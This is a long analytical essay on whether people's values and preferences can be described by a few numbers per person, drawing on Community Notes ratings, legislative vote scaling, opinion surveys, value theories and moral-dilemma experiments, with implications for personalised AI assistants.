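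The one-axis model does not show why these notes score low. It represents them as unpopular but not very divisive, even though people at one end of the second axis support them. Whether X should publish them is a separate question. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the current rule, while requiring it across either one would be more lenient.

The missing information is more clearly a loss for an assistant serving one person. An assistant that took the average to mean everyone was lukewarm would give poor advice both to people who love an option and to people who can't stand it. The second axis improves overall accuracy modestly, but for these notes it distinguishes between opposite reactions.

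### Who rates, and what they rate

Community Notes ratings may make people's preferences look simpler than they are, because raters choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues report that most ratings came from people who came across a note during normal use of Twitter, and that people were more likely to rate notes on posts by accounts they followed. People also write notes on posts they object to. This selection favours public disputes in which people already have a side, so a strong political axis is unsurprising. People's views on subjects they never argue about online may follow other dimensions or none.

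Even within Community Notes, results vary widely by subject. In the data used by Andreou and Sirivianos, X published 27.2% of the notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration, where raters were about twice as far apart on the first axis. As with the film ratings, the held-out ratings also come from people who chose what to rate.

According to Laprevotte, X sometimes shows people notes at random and labels the resulting ratings. Laprevotte used these ratings to judge the quality of notes, but they would also make a better test of the viewpoint axes than ordinary ratings. If positions learned from ordinary ratings predicted the random-note ratings equally well, self-selection would be a smaller worry.

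In the main refit, the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings, and the average was about 200 ratings per person. Because of the penalty, two clear political camps appear only among people with at least 50 ratings. The tests therefore show that two numbers describe heavy raters fairly well, but not that an assistant could learn those numbers from a dozen choices.

The ratings are also not always sincere opinions. Since September 2022, contributors have had a score that rises when their ratings match a note's final outcome, and they need a high enough score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched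 their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues think people began to rate strategically, anticipating what the majority would decide. Twitter also changed owners that October, so the new score may not be the only cause. But if people did rate strategically, some ratings are predictions of other people's opinions, and the table understates how much raters disagree.

Even a sincere rating is a judgement about a public argument. Someone who rates a note about vaccine side effects is deciding whether it corrects a post fairly, not whether to have the vaccine. Two political allies have a shared reason to rate the note the same way, but one may have a heart condition and the other a newborn at home. An assistant could not learn from their ratings how either of them weighs those risks.

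## Legislators' votes, citizens' policy opinions and value surveys

Unlike people who rate Community Notes, legislators and survey respondents say which policies they want, and that is closer to what an assistant would need to know. Members of Congress also vote on hundreds of the same questions, so the table of their votes has few empty cells.

### Placing legislators on an axis

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known model of these votes, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It gives each legislator an ideal point, much as PAL does for each user. It also gives each vote two positions, one for the policy that results if the proposal passes and one for the policy that results if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to them. If $d_Y$ and $d_N$ are a legislator's distances from the two outcomes, the probability of a yes vote in one dimension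 is roughly

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\beta\left[e^{-d_Y^2/2} - e^{-d_N^2/2}\right]\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how reliably legislators vote for the closer outcome. Suppose that $\beta$ is 5, passing a bill would put policy at 0.3, and rejecting it would leave policy at −0.5. A legislator at 0.5 votes yes 97% of the time, and one at −0.5 votes yes 9% of the time. A legislator at −0.1, halfway between the outcomes, is equally likely to vote either way, and this point is called the cut point.

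For 100 legislators and 500 votes, Lewis and Poole count 1,101 parameters in the one-dimensional model (one per legislator, two per vote and one for the whole model), which describe 50,000 individual choices. A second dimension doubles the count to 2,202. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) uses a common variant based on squared distances. As in PAL, this variant is equivalent to an ordinary factor model with one user weight per dimension.

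Raw accuracy can be misleading here because many votes are lopsided. If a bill passes by 95 to 5, predicting that everyone votes yes is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore measure how many of the errors made by always predicting the majority side the model removes. The aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE, adds this up over all votes:

$$\text{APRE} = \frac{\sum_j (\text{minority votes}_j - \text{model errors}_j)}{\sum_j \text{minority votes}_j}$$

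On a 60–40 vote, predicting that everyone votes with the majority produces 40 errors. A model that makes eight errors is right 92% of the time and has an APRE of 32/40, or 0.8. On a 95–5 vote, a model that makes four errors is right 96% of the time, but its APRE is only 1/5, or 0.2.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, calculated the APRE for each US Senate from 1945 to 2010. In recent Senates, a single dimension brings the APRE close to its maximum of 1, and a second adds almost nothing. The second dimension mattered more in the mid-twentieth century, when civil rights divided northern from southern members largely independently of the left–right divide. One number now seems to describe a senator's preferences on hundreds of questions.

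### What party polarisation hides

Aldrich and colleagues object that two parties moving apart can produce the same result, however many dimensions members disagree on. Suppose senators differ on ten unrelated issues, by the same amount on each, so that any one axis accounts for 10% of the variance in their positions. If the two parties are equal in size and move apart on four of those issues until their averages on each are four within-party standard deviations apart, the axis between the parties then accounts for 65% of the variance, and each of the nine other axes for less than 4%. Yet within each party, senators still disagree on all ten issues as much as before.

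To test whether this would distort the model's results, Aldrich and colleagues simulated 101 senators with between one and 20 true dimensions of preference, and had them vote on 525 randomly placed proposals. When the parties didn't differ, one dimension explained the votes as well as it does in the real Senate only if there were no more than about three true dimensions. When the parties were three standard deviations apart on a few dimensions, one dimension typically did that well even if there were fifteen true dimensions. Most of the exceptions were simulations in which the parties differed on only one dimension. They liken the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, to a gap of three or four standard deviations, so a gap of three is not extreme.

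Testing on held-out votes doesn't solve this problem. Those votes also split mostly along party lines, so a dimension that matters only within the parties hardly improves the score.

Aldrich and colleagues instead fitted the model to each party separately. In the simulations, this gave roughly the right number of dimensions however far apart the parties were. In the real Senate, it showed no trend towards fewer dimensions between 1945 and 2010. By eye, the real votes looked more like a simulation with five dimensions and a widening gap between the parties than one with a single dimension, but this was not a formal test.

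Fitting parties separately also has weaknesses. If senators of the same party have become more alike, random variation makes up more of their remaining disagreement, so one axis would explain less of the voting within a party even if only one existed. The simulation does not capture this because it keeps the variation within each party constant as the parties move apart. The method also relies on votes that split a party, and party leaders may allow those on some subjects and avoid them on others.

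Other research suggests that parties create some of the structure. Aldrich and colleagues cite Jenkins's studies of the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and whose votes lacked the usual stable, low-dimensional pattern. They also cite Lee's finding that votes with no obvious ideological content, such as those on distributing public money, fall on the main axis whenever the parties take opposite sides. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* finds one dimension when it pools the votes of a whole Congress but several within most major bills and policy areas. This difference matters for an assistant because it would help with one decision at a time.

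But party pressure can't explain everything. Senators' positions are fairly consistent over time, even relative to others in their own party. Marble and Tyler found that their model predicted politicians' answers to good surveys nearly as well as it predicted their votes, and politicians face less pressure to follow the party in a survey. So one number does capture something lasting about a politician, though that may be mostly which side they are on. A fair test of how much more it adds would compare its predictions with those from party membership alone.

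### Separating three kinds of variation in citizens' opinions

Citizens' opinions are much less structured than politicians'. Lauderdale and colleagues compared state legislators with ordinary Americans on policy questions both groups had answered. One ideological dimension accounted for 55% of the variation among the legislators and 15% among the citizens. The legislators' result shows that the method can detect strong structure.

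Their split of citizens' opinions into 1/7 ideology, 3/7 idiosyncratic preference and 3/7 instability depends on asking people the same questions more than once. Suppose every question has exactly these shares and all the answers run from left to right. Only ideology links a person's answers to different questions, such as those on taxes and abortion, so those answers correlate at 1/7, or 0.14. Two answers to the same tax question also share the person's idiosyncratic preference about taxes, so they correlate at 4/7, or 0.57. The share of ideology is therefore 0.14, the share of idiosyncratic preference is the rise from 0.14 to 0.57, and the remaining 0.43 is instability.

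The actual calculation is more complex because people choose from ordered categories, not a continuous scale. The model therefore assumes a hidden continuous opinion and estimates the points at which people switch from one category to the next. It also lets the three shares differ from question to question. With these refinements, ideology's estimated share is 14% (95% interval 11% to 17%).

Adding a second dimension raises the ideological share from 14% to 24% and leaves instability unchanged, so the extra ten points come from variation that the one-dimensional model classified as idiosyncratic. One dimension captures about a quarter of people's stable differences, and two capture about 44%. An assistant that stored only two numbers per person would therefore miss more than half of what it could in principle learn.

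Some of the idiosyncratic share may come from asking only 13 questions. If people differ in their general attitude to drugs, for instance, and only the marijuana question touches on it, that attitude counts as idiosyncratic. With ten questions about drugs, it would appear as another latent dimension. The assistant could then learn about the attitude from one drug question and use it to predict answers to the others, but it would need an extra number per person.

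The shares also differ between issues. The four most ideological were Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people), taxes, social security and health care, which all concern the size of government. The four with the most stable answers were immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care. People have firm views on immigration and marijuana, but their opinions on other issues hardly predict those views. Answers about unions were unstable and unrelated to ideology, so many respondents may not have had a real opinion on them.

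Lauderdale and colleagues also split the respondents by how much they knew about politics. Ideology accounted for 23% of the variation among the more knowledgeable half and 12% among the rest, while instability accounted for 38% and 51%. Idiosyncratic preference accounted for about the same share in both halves, 39% and 37%.

The two halves also had different ideological dimensions. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable half and among the worst in the more knowledgeable half. This is a problem for any model that fits a single basis to everyone, because the same answer about guns should change user weights by different amounts in the two groups, and the shared basis would be a compromise between them.

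The ideological share also depends on the answer categories. The original questions offered up to seven positions, from extreme left to extreme right. When Lauderdale and colleagues kept only whether a person wanted to move policy left, move it right or leave it alone, the ideological share rose from 14% to 20%, and instability fell by the same amount. People are more consistent about the direction in which they want policy to move than about how far. The higher share may be encouraging for an assistant that needs only the direction, but some decisions, such as how much to give to charity, also require the amount.

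### Few dimensions, weak predictions

Marble and Tyler dispute that a second dimension is needed to describe citizens' opinions. They hid some answers and predicted them from the rest. For both politicians and the public, they found no evidence that models with several dimensions predicted better than a model with one. Some of the larger models overfitted so badly that they did worse than a model with no ideal points.

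The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the population a second dimension accounts for, whereas Marble and Tyler tested whether it improves predictions. Even if a second dimension is real, a dozen answers may be too few to place each person on it when nearly half of the variation in those answers is instability. The prediction result is more relevant to an assistant meant to learn from a few dozen choices.

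Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from their importance, which they call constraint. Constraint is how much better one can predict a person's opinions after learning their ideal point. They measure it by comparing the ideal-point model with one that assigns everyone the same probability of giving a particular answer to each question. Ideal points improve predictions much less for the public than for politicians, and the difference remains when both groups answer the same questions.

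So public opinion can be one-dimensional and still hard to predict. If only a weak left–right dimension connects people's opinions, knowing someone's position on it won't help much to predict their views, and adding a second dimension won't improve the prediction. Marble and Tyler give the example of an economic conservative who supports generous unemployment benefits, perhaps because they were once unemployed. An assistant that relied on this person's left–right position would get their view on benefits wrong, and asking about other issues wouldn't correct the error. The assistant would have to know about the unemployment or ask about benefits directly.

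*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, by Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, tests whether people act on their idiosyncratic opinions, using a large panel of British people surveyed in 2018–19. It compares three accounts of voters. In the first, a few ideological dimensions organise people's opinions. In the second, most people have no meaningful opinion on most issues and at best repeat their party's line. In the third, people have real opinions on some issues, but in combinations that ideology doesn't predict. The book finds some truth in all three, so a model that dropped idiosyncratic opinions would lose some of the views people act on.

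### Measurement error and party cues

A rival group of researchers think citizens' opinions are better organised than they look, because vague or badly worded questions add random error that makes people seem inconsistent and hides the links between their opinions. The usual remedy is to average a person's answers to several questions so that the errors cancel out. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that the instability and incoherence of public opinion are overstated.

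*The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) shows that averaging people's answers to several questions gives a more stable measure over time, using a survey that asked 475 Americans four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Answers to a single question correlated at 0.43 on average between the two years, and the average of all four correlated at 0.61.

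But averaging also removes idiosyncratic preferences. Suppose the 13 questions that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed all have the average variance shares and run in the same ideological direction. In a person's average answer, the ideological part keeps its full variance, while the variance of the other two parts falls to a thirteenth. Ideology then accounts for 68% of the variance in the average, which correlates at 0.84 between the two surveys, but it still accounts for only 14% of the variance in a single answer. Averaging is a good way to place someone on a dimension, but an assistant predicting their view of one policy needs the idiosyncratic preferences that averaging removes.

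Freeder and colleagues instead attribute the instability to people not knowing the candidates' positions. They checked whether people correctly placed the two presidential candidates relative to each other on each of four issues, and counted a placement as correct only if it was right in both years. Economic opinions in 1972 and 1976 correlated at 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, but at 0.36 among those who did so on none, even after averaging. Correlations varied much less with general political knowledge, from 0.57 to 0.67. If badly worded questions were the main cause of instability, they should have affected people who knew the candidates' positions too.

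Freeder and colleagues conclude from this and later surveys that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mainly people who know their party's positions and agree with them. This seems to conflict with the evidence for widespread idiosyncratic opinion. The averaging could explain part of the difference, since someone with one firm, unusual view on health insurance and no settled view on anything else would look unstable on a four-question economic scale.

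It also isn't clear why people who know the parties' positions have more stable opinions. People who care about an issue may learn where the parties stand on it, or people who know where their party stands may adopt its position. Freeder and colleagues take no view on this, but it matters a great deal for compact value models. If people follow their party, their opinions have low rank because they share a source of advice, and a weight learned from those opinions may be useless on questions where the party has no position, which include most of the decisions someone would bring to a personal assistant.

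The structure has also changed over time. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, analysed American election surveys from 1980 to 2016 with a model in which an issue's link to the left–right dimension can strengthen or weaken. Opinions increasingly fitted a single dimension, as social and cultural issues joined economic ones on it. This happened among people at every level of political sophistication. Hare argues that the parties took clearer and more consistent positions, so voters could see which opinions went together. Hare also cites evidence that the opposite happened in Britain from the 1990s, when the parties moved closer together and voters' views lined up less closely with party.

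If that is right, the rank of human values can vary, and a shared basis fitted in one decade or country could be wrong in another. Even if a person's opinions stayed the same, what they predict about the person's other views might change. For example, opposition to abortion was a weaker predictor of an American's views on tax in the 1970s than it is today.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Policy opinions may be a poor guide to the rank of people's values because they depend on parties and news. Psychologists have tried to measure more basic values directly. The most influential theory, by Shalom Schwartz, arranges values in a circle. People who give unusual priority to one value, such as power, tend to give more to its neighbours, such as achievement, and less to the value opposite. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a refined version with 19 values and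 two axes. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) to self-enhancement (one's own success and power).

A perfect circle would need only two numbers per person. If value $k$ sits at angle $\phi_k$, person $i$'s priority for it, relative to the average person's, would be

$$s_{ik} = a_i \cos\phi_k + b_i \sin\phi_k$$

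where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the person's positions on the two axes. Someone with $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$ gives the most extra priority to the value at 0° and the least to the one at 180°, and is average on those at 90° and 270°. Two user weights would fix the person's priorities for all 19 values.

However, the circle can be clear even when the two numbers are poor predictors. Suppose they account for 20% of the variation in each value and the rest is idiosyncratic or unstable. Two values 30° apart then correlate at 0.2 × cos 30°, or 0.17, and opposite values at −0.2. These correlations are weak, but a survey of 10,000 people measures them to within about 0.02, which is enough to recover the circle. Researchers could therefore confirm Schwartz's arrangement in many countries even if a person's position on the circle left 80% of the variation in their priorities unexplained. Judging whether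 the circle would help an assistant requires knowing how much individual variation it explains, preferably on held-out answers.

### Averages for whole countries

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel proposed the two axes that Zhang and colleagues used in their five-country survey. One runs from traditional values, such as deference to religion and authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and taking part in public life. Researchers often use the axes to compare countries, placing each country by averaging its people's answers to survey questions.

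Two axes can describe countries' averages very well even if they describe individuals badly. In this made-up example, four people in each of three countries answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Average answers | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 1, 1 | 1, 5, 1 | 1, 1, 5 |
| Centre | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 2, 2 | 2, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 6 |
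| South | 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 3, 3 | 3, 7, 3 | 3, 3, 7 |

One number per country reproduces every average exactly, so the table of averages has rank one. But within a country, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. In North, for example, two people answer 5 to the first question, and one of them answers 5 to the second while the other answers 1. Differences between countries account for only 1/7 of the variation between individuals. The best single axis for the 12 people accounts for 43% of their variation and the other two for 29% each, so all three are needed to reproduce the individual answers.

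Larger samples make the contrast stronger. If each country had 1,000 respondents and 1/7 of individual variation still lay between countries, about 99% of the variation in country averages would reflect real differences between countries, because differences among people within each country would nearly cancel out. A map of countries can therefore be accurate and stable from one survey to the next but of little use for predicting what any one resident wants.

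Only the variance explained between individuals, not between countries, bears on compact value models. An assistant that assumed a user shared their country's average values would usually be wrong in the example, since nobody in North gives the average answer to any question.

The axes that describe differences between countries may not describe differences between individuals. For example, rich countries might be both more secular and more tolerant than poor ones because of their history, even if the two traits are uncorrelated within each country. An analysis of country averages would then find one dimension, while an analysis of individuals within a country would find two.

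### Choosing questions that fit the scale

The people who write a questionnaire also influence its rank. They often try out a long list of questions, keep those whose answers correlate, and drop the rest. This makes sense if the aim is to measure one trait accurately with few questions. But the dropped questions are often those on which people have idiosyncratic views, so the finished questionnaire makes people look simpler than the original list did.

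Suppose a latent dimension accounts for 40% of the variation in ten questions and none in another ten. Its share over all twenty is 20%. If the researchers keep only the first ten, its share rises to 40%, although the people and their opinions are the same. In the survey of American policy opinions, someone who wanted a clean left–right scale might keep the questions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care and drop the one on immigration, about which people's views are firm but mostly idiosyncratic. The scale would then have a stronger single dimension, but an assistant that relied on it would have no information about one of the user's most settled opinions.

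Writing new questions to match a theory has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to write 140 moral statements, labeled each with its main value from the theory's 19, and had two experts check that the set covered the whole circle. They had 35 people from 22 countries sort the statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority, with a fixed number in each column. A factor analysis gave three factors, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency and Liberty & Accountability. The experts' check ensured that no region of the circle was missing, but it couldn't reveal a kind of value that the theory leaves out.

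These three factors don't correspond to three dimensions of difference between people either. The analysis groups people who sort the statements in similar ways, without first subtracting each statement's average position. Anything that nearly everyone agrees on therefore shows up as a factor, like the common scores in the toy table. This may partly explain why 22 of the 35 people belong mainly to Empathic Protection, and only eight and five to the other two. The factors barely changed when Zheng and colleagues left out one person at a time, so no single participant was responsible for them, but different statements could still have produced different factors.

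A better way to find the rank of people's values would be to draw questions at random from the decisions they face, and keep the questions that don't fit a low-rank model. Those decisions involve particular circumstances as well as general priorities. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the values people state may not match what they do in a specific situation, so a short description that reproduced all of someone's questionnaire answers could still predict their choices poorly.

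## Moral dilemmas compared with film choices

People answer questionnaires about their values in general, but a moral dilemma requires them to choose in a particular case. If compressibility is mainly a feature of consumer tastes, a model with a few numbers per person should do worse on dilemmas than on films. Wojtowicz and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running the same experiment on both.

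### Ten dimensions for each subject

To get a short list of qualities on which the options differ, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons why someone might choose either option in each of 100 pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions. These include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition for dilemmas, and emotional depth, humour, suspense and action for films. The language model also judged which of two options had more of each quality. The researchers used these judgments to find a direction for each dimension in the options' embeddings, which each contain 4,096 numbers.

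They then recruited 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films, and each person made 20 choices. For the everyday dilemmas, the question was "Which action is more ethical or understandable?", and for the films it was "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ten user weights to 19 of a person's choices, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for every choice.

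About a third of the people only made choices. For them, the test was whether the ten named dimensions predicted better than ten random directions in the same embeddings. After each choice, the others also saw three guesses about their preferences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". One group could confirm or remove each guess, and another could change its strength. For these two groups, the test was whether their corrections improved on the named dimensions alone. The table gives the gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

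| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named dimensions, against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing guesses, against choices alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing the strength of guesses, against choices alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped about as much on moral dilemmas as on films. The 1.3-point difference between the two gains is too small to be good evidence of a real difference. In the groups that corrected guesses, the gain had a standard deviation of about 11 points across people. If it varied as much among those who only made choices, the standard error of the difference is also about 1.3 points.

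People's approval of a profile was a poor guide to its accuracy. On films, the predictions didn't improve when people confirmed or removed guesses, but people still preferred the profile that used their corrections.

### What the gains leave open

Wojtowicz and colleagues state these gains but show the accuracy only in charts. With the named dimensions, accuracy rises steadily as the number of choices grows, while with the random directions it stays flat. Their simulations give a rough idea of the level to expect. Each simulated person cared strongly about two or three of the ten dimensions and ignored the rest, so the model had exactly the right form. After 20 choices, it predicted only 58.7% of choices correctly on dilemmas and 64.7% on films, compared with 52.2% and 55.1% for the random directions. These figures are lower partly because the simulated people chose somewhat inconsistently,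 but 20 choices are also very few for estimating ten weights.

Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them cover, on average, 0.24% (10/4,096) of the variation between options, while the named dimensions cover about 15%. Ten principal components are a harder test because they cover the most variation that any ten directions can, about 26% for the dilemmas and 31% for the films. The named dimensions still predicted better than the components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. A list of plausible reasons for choosing therefore seems to be at least as good a starting point as the largest differences between the texts.

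Like the components in Decomposed Reward Models, the 15% figure describes how the options differ, not how people differ, so it doesn't mean that ten dimensions capture 15% of what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues also chose the number ten based on how much of the variation between options the dimensions cover. They didn't test whether five or twenty would predict people's choices better, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many dimensions distinguish one person from another.

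A more serious gap is that Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test a model that gives everyone the same weights. If nearly everybody prefers the action with more moral integrity, some or all of the 8.1 points could come from preferences people share. *Computational analysis of 100 k choice dilemmas* gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, models based on the attributes of the options predicted people's choices in everyday dilemmas better than models based on demographics or personality. The data from the Wojtowicz experiment are public, so anyone could check by giving each person the average of other people's weights, much as Eldagla and colleagues did for LoRe.

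The procedure may also have made the named dimensions look more important than they are. Before the main task, everyone did five practice rounds that explained some of the dimensions and asked which option had more of each. This practice may have led people to give qualities such as privacy or tradition more thought than usual.

The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and the question was which action is more ethical or understandable. Someone can find it understandable to lie to a dying parent and still not do it. An assistant acting for that person would need to know what they would do, or want done, in a real situation.

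### Whom a self-driving car should hit

The Moral Machine experiment asked people which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when a crash is about to happen. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, estimated how many rankings of pedestrians underlie people's answers. They used only dilemmas with one pedestrian on each side and compared 50 kinds of pedestrian, such as a pregnant woman or an executive, some crossing legally and others not.

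Pooled votes can reveal several rankings because votes from different rankings can form a cycle. Suppose that a third of votes follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B. Two thirds of votes then favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. No single list of scores could produce this pattern, but three consistent rankings do. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

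$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_{ik}-s_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of votes that follow ranking $k$, $s_{ik}$ is the score of pedestrian $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of the ranking's votes that are coin tosses.

The human votes split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the votes, favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, is roughly the reverse and favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% follow a ranking that Chawla and colleagues don't interpret. They calculate the effective number of rankings as 2.57, using a formula that would give 3 if the shares were equal and 1 if a single ranking had all the votes.

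If every person always followed one of these rankings, a compact value model would only need to record which ranking each person follows. But the model used here assigns rankings to votes and ignores who cast them. Pooled votes therefore can't show whether 59% of people always protect the vulnerable or everyone does so 59% of the time.

Even the number of rankings is less certain for people than for language models, the study's main subject. Chawla and colleagues tested their mixture on held-out choices by seven language models, and it usually predicted those choices at least as well as a single ranking did. They report no such test for the human votes. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like extra rankings.

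The dilemmas limit how many dimensions anyone could find. Each pedestrian is one of 60 combinations of a category and a crossing signal, which describe attributes such as age, sex, occupation, status and whether the person is crossing legally. If people score pedestrians by adding up points for these attributes, the table of scores can't have a higher rank than the number of attributes, however complicated people's moral views are. Choices between two pedestrians also can't reveal a disagreement about whether a passenger accepts more risk than a pedestrian.

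Models of individuals have the same limit. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites several earlier models in which a person trades off a few features chosen in advance, including those published in 2018 by Noothigattu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. Such a model needs only one weight per feature for each person. It is compact because the researchers chose only a few features, much as the preferences of LoRe's synthetic users had a rank of at most ten because they were based on ten reward models.

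### Who should get the kidney

Studies of kidney allocation also use a fixed list of features, but they repeat questions, which lets researchers estimate a noise ceiling. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared every time, with the patients' sides and the order of the features changed to make the repeats harder to spot.

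In one repeated pair from the larger study, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent, had waited two years longer than B and was underweight. Patient B would gain twenty years and be able to work more hours than A, but was obese. People chose A 52.9% of the time overall, but each person was mostly consistent, giving their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average.

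Across the three controversial pairs in that study, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 62.7% of the time, and always predicting each person's own usual choice would be right 86.7% of the time. Knowing the individual could therefore improve accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. This is a slight overestimate, because even someone who chose by tossing a coin twenty times would make their more frequent choice 59% of the time on average. On the three uncontroversial pairs, predicting the majority's choice would be right more than 99% of the time, so a personal model could add almost nothing.

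These results are strong evidence that people have lasting individual preferences about moral questions, at least in cases chosen to divide them. Moral answers also look more stable than judgments of AI responses. Allowing for differences in consistency between people, the same person's two answers to a controversial pair would match about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. But the results don't show whether a few numbers can capture how people's preferences differ.

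Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. The researchers described the patients by eight features, including the years of life to be gained, the number of children, past drinking and past violent crimes. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

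Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model with one weight per feature to each person's answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each child a patient has. If patient A would gain ten more years than B, and B has one more child, A leads by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the person picks A 62% of the time. If B instead has two more children, the patients are tied. People changed their answers most often on pairs that were close to a tie under their own weights, as the model predicts.

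However, the weights seem to change. Keswani and colleagues fitted separate weights to each session and compared the predictions. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so predictions from two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person never changed. But agreement between sessions fell as the time between them grew, which estimation error alone wouldn't cause. Some people's weights became concentrated on fewer features over time, while for others the changes looked random. For people whose answers and weights were both unstable, prediction error was 5–16% higher than for stable people, and it increased over time.

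Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes in a person's weights that come from reflection but ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. It is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone. Someone who gradually stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is unfair to do so, or may just want to finish the survey faster.

### Do people add up points?

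A short list of weights describes a person well only if the person's judgments behave like a weighted sum. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people explained how they chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Some more or less added up points for each patient. Others decided by one prominent feature, and a few had no clear strategy or changed strategy from one pair to the next.

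A weighted sum can imitate someone who always decides by the same feature, because a large enough weight on that feature will outweigh all the others, but it can't imitate someone who decides by whichever feature differs most between the two patients. Suppose one patient is three steps ahead on life gained, and the other is two steps ahead on both waiting time and dependents. This person picks the first patient, so three times the weight on life gained must exceed twice the sum of the other two weights. The same must hold when waiting time or dependents is the feature with the three-step lead. Added together, these three conditions require three times the total weight to exceed four times the total weight, which is impossible if the weights are positive.

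The person's rule is nevertheless simple enough to state in one sentence. Low rank is only one way a person's values can be compact, and a model that fits weights may treat a different kind of simplicity as idiosyncratic preference or noise.

Some of the people interviewed also changed their minds while explaining themselves. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another began to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the operation. Several said they needed more information and that it might change their answer. These people may not have had settled weights for a model to find, because they were still working out what they thought.

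### Conflict within one person

Flanigan and Si argue that answers may also be unstable because a person can hold several priorities that each carry real authority and don't reduce to a single ranking. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers. In another, it will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. You might be unable to decide in the first case because both outcomes matter so much, and in the second because neither does.

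Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for the two options separate. Let $s^+$ be the total weight of the priorities that favour one option and $s^-$ the total weight of those that favour the other. In a simplified version of the mother example, saving more people and saving family each have a weight of 0.5, so both totals are 0.5. For the bag and the sandwich, both totals are zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, $s^+ - s^-$, which is zero in both examples, so it gives each option a probability of 0.5. The sum, $s^+ + s^-$, is 1 in the first example and zero in the second. Flanigan and Si call it indifference when the sum is small, and conflict when the sum is large but the difference is small by comparison.

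A survey that forces an answer loses this information, and the answer can mislead. People who are torn may choose at random or fall back on a habit, such as always siding with family. A model fitted to those answers would then rank family above any number of strangers. Flanigan and Si simulated several such habits and found that the habits made the learned preferences much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. When simulated people could answer that they were undecided, the model needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences.

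The kidney answers were least stable when the features were evenly split. Conflict could explain this, but so could a plain weighted sum, since those pairs are often close to a tie. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing pairs with the same difference in score but different numbers of opposing features. If conflict matters, people should find the pairs with more opposing features harder, whereas the weighted sum predicts that all the pairs will be equally hard.

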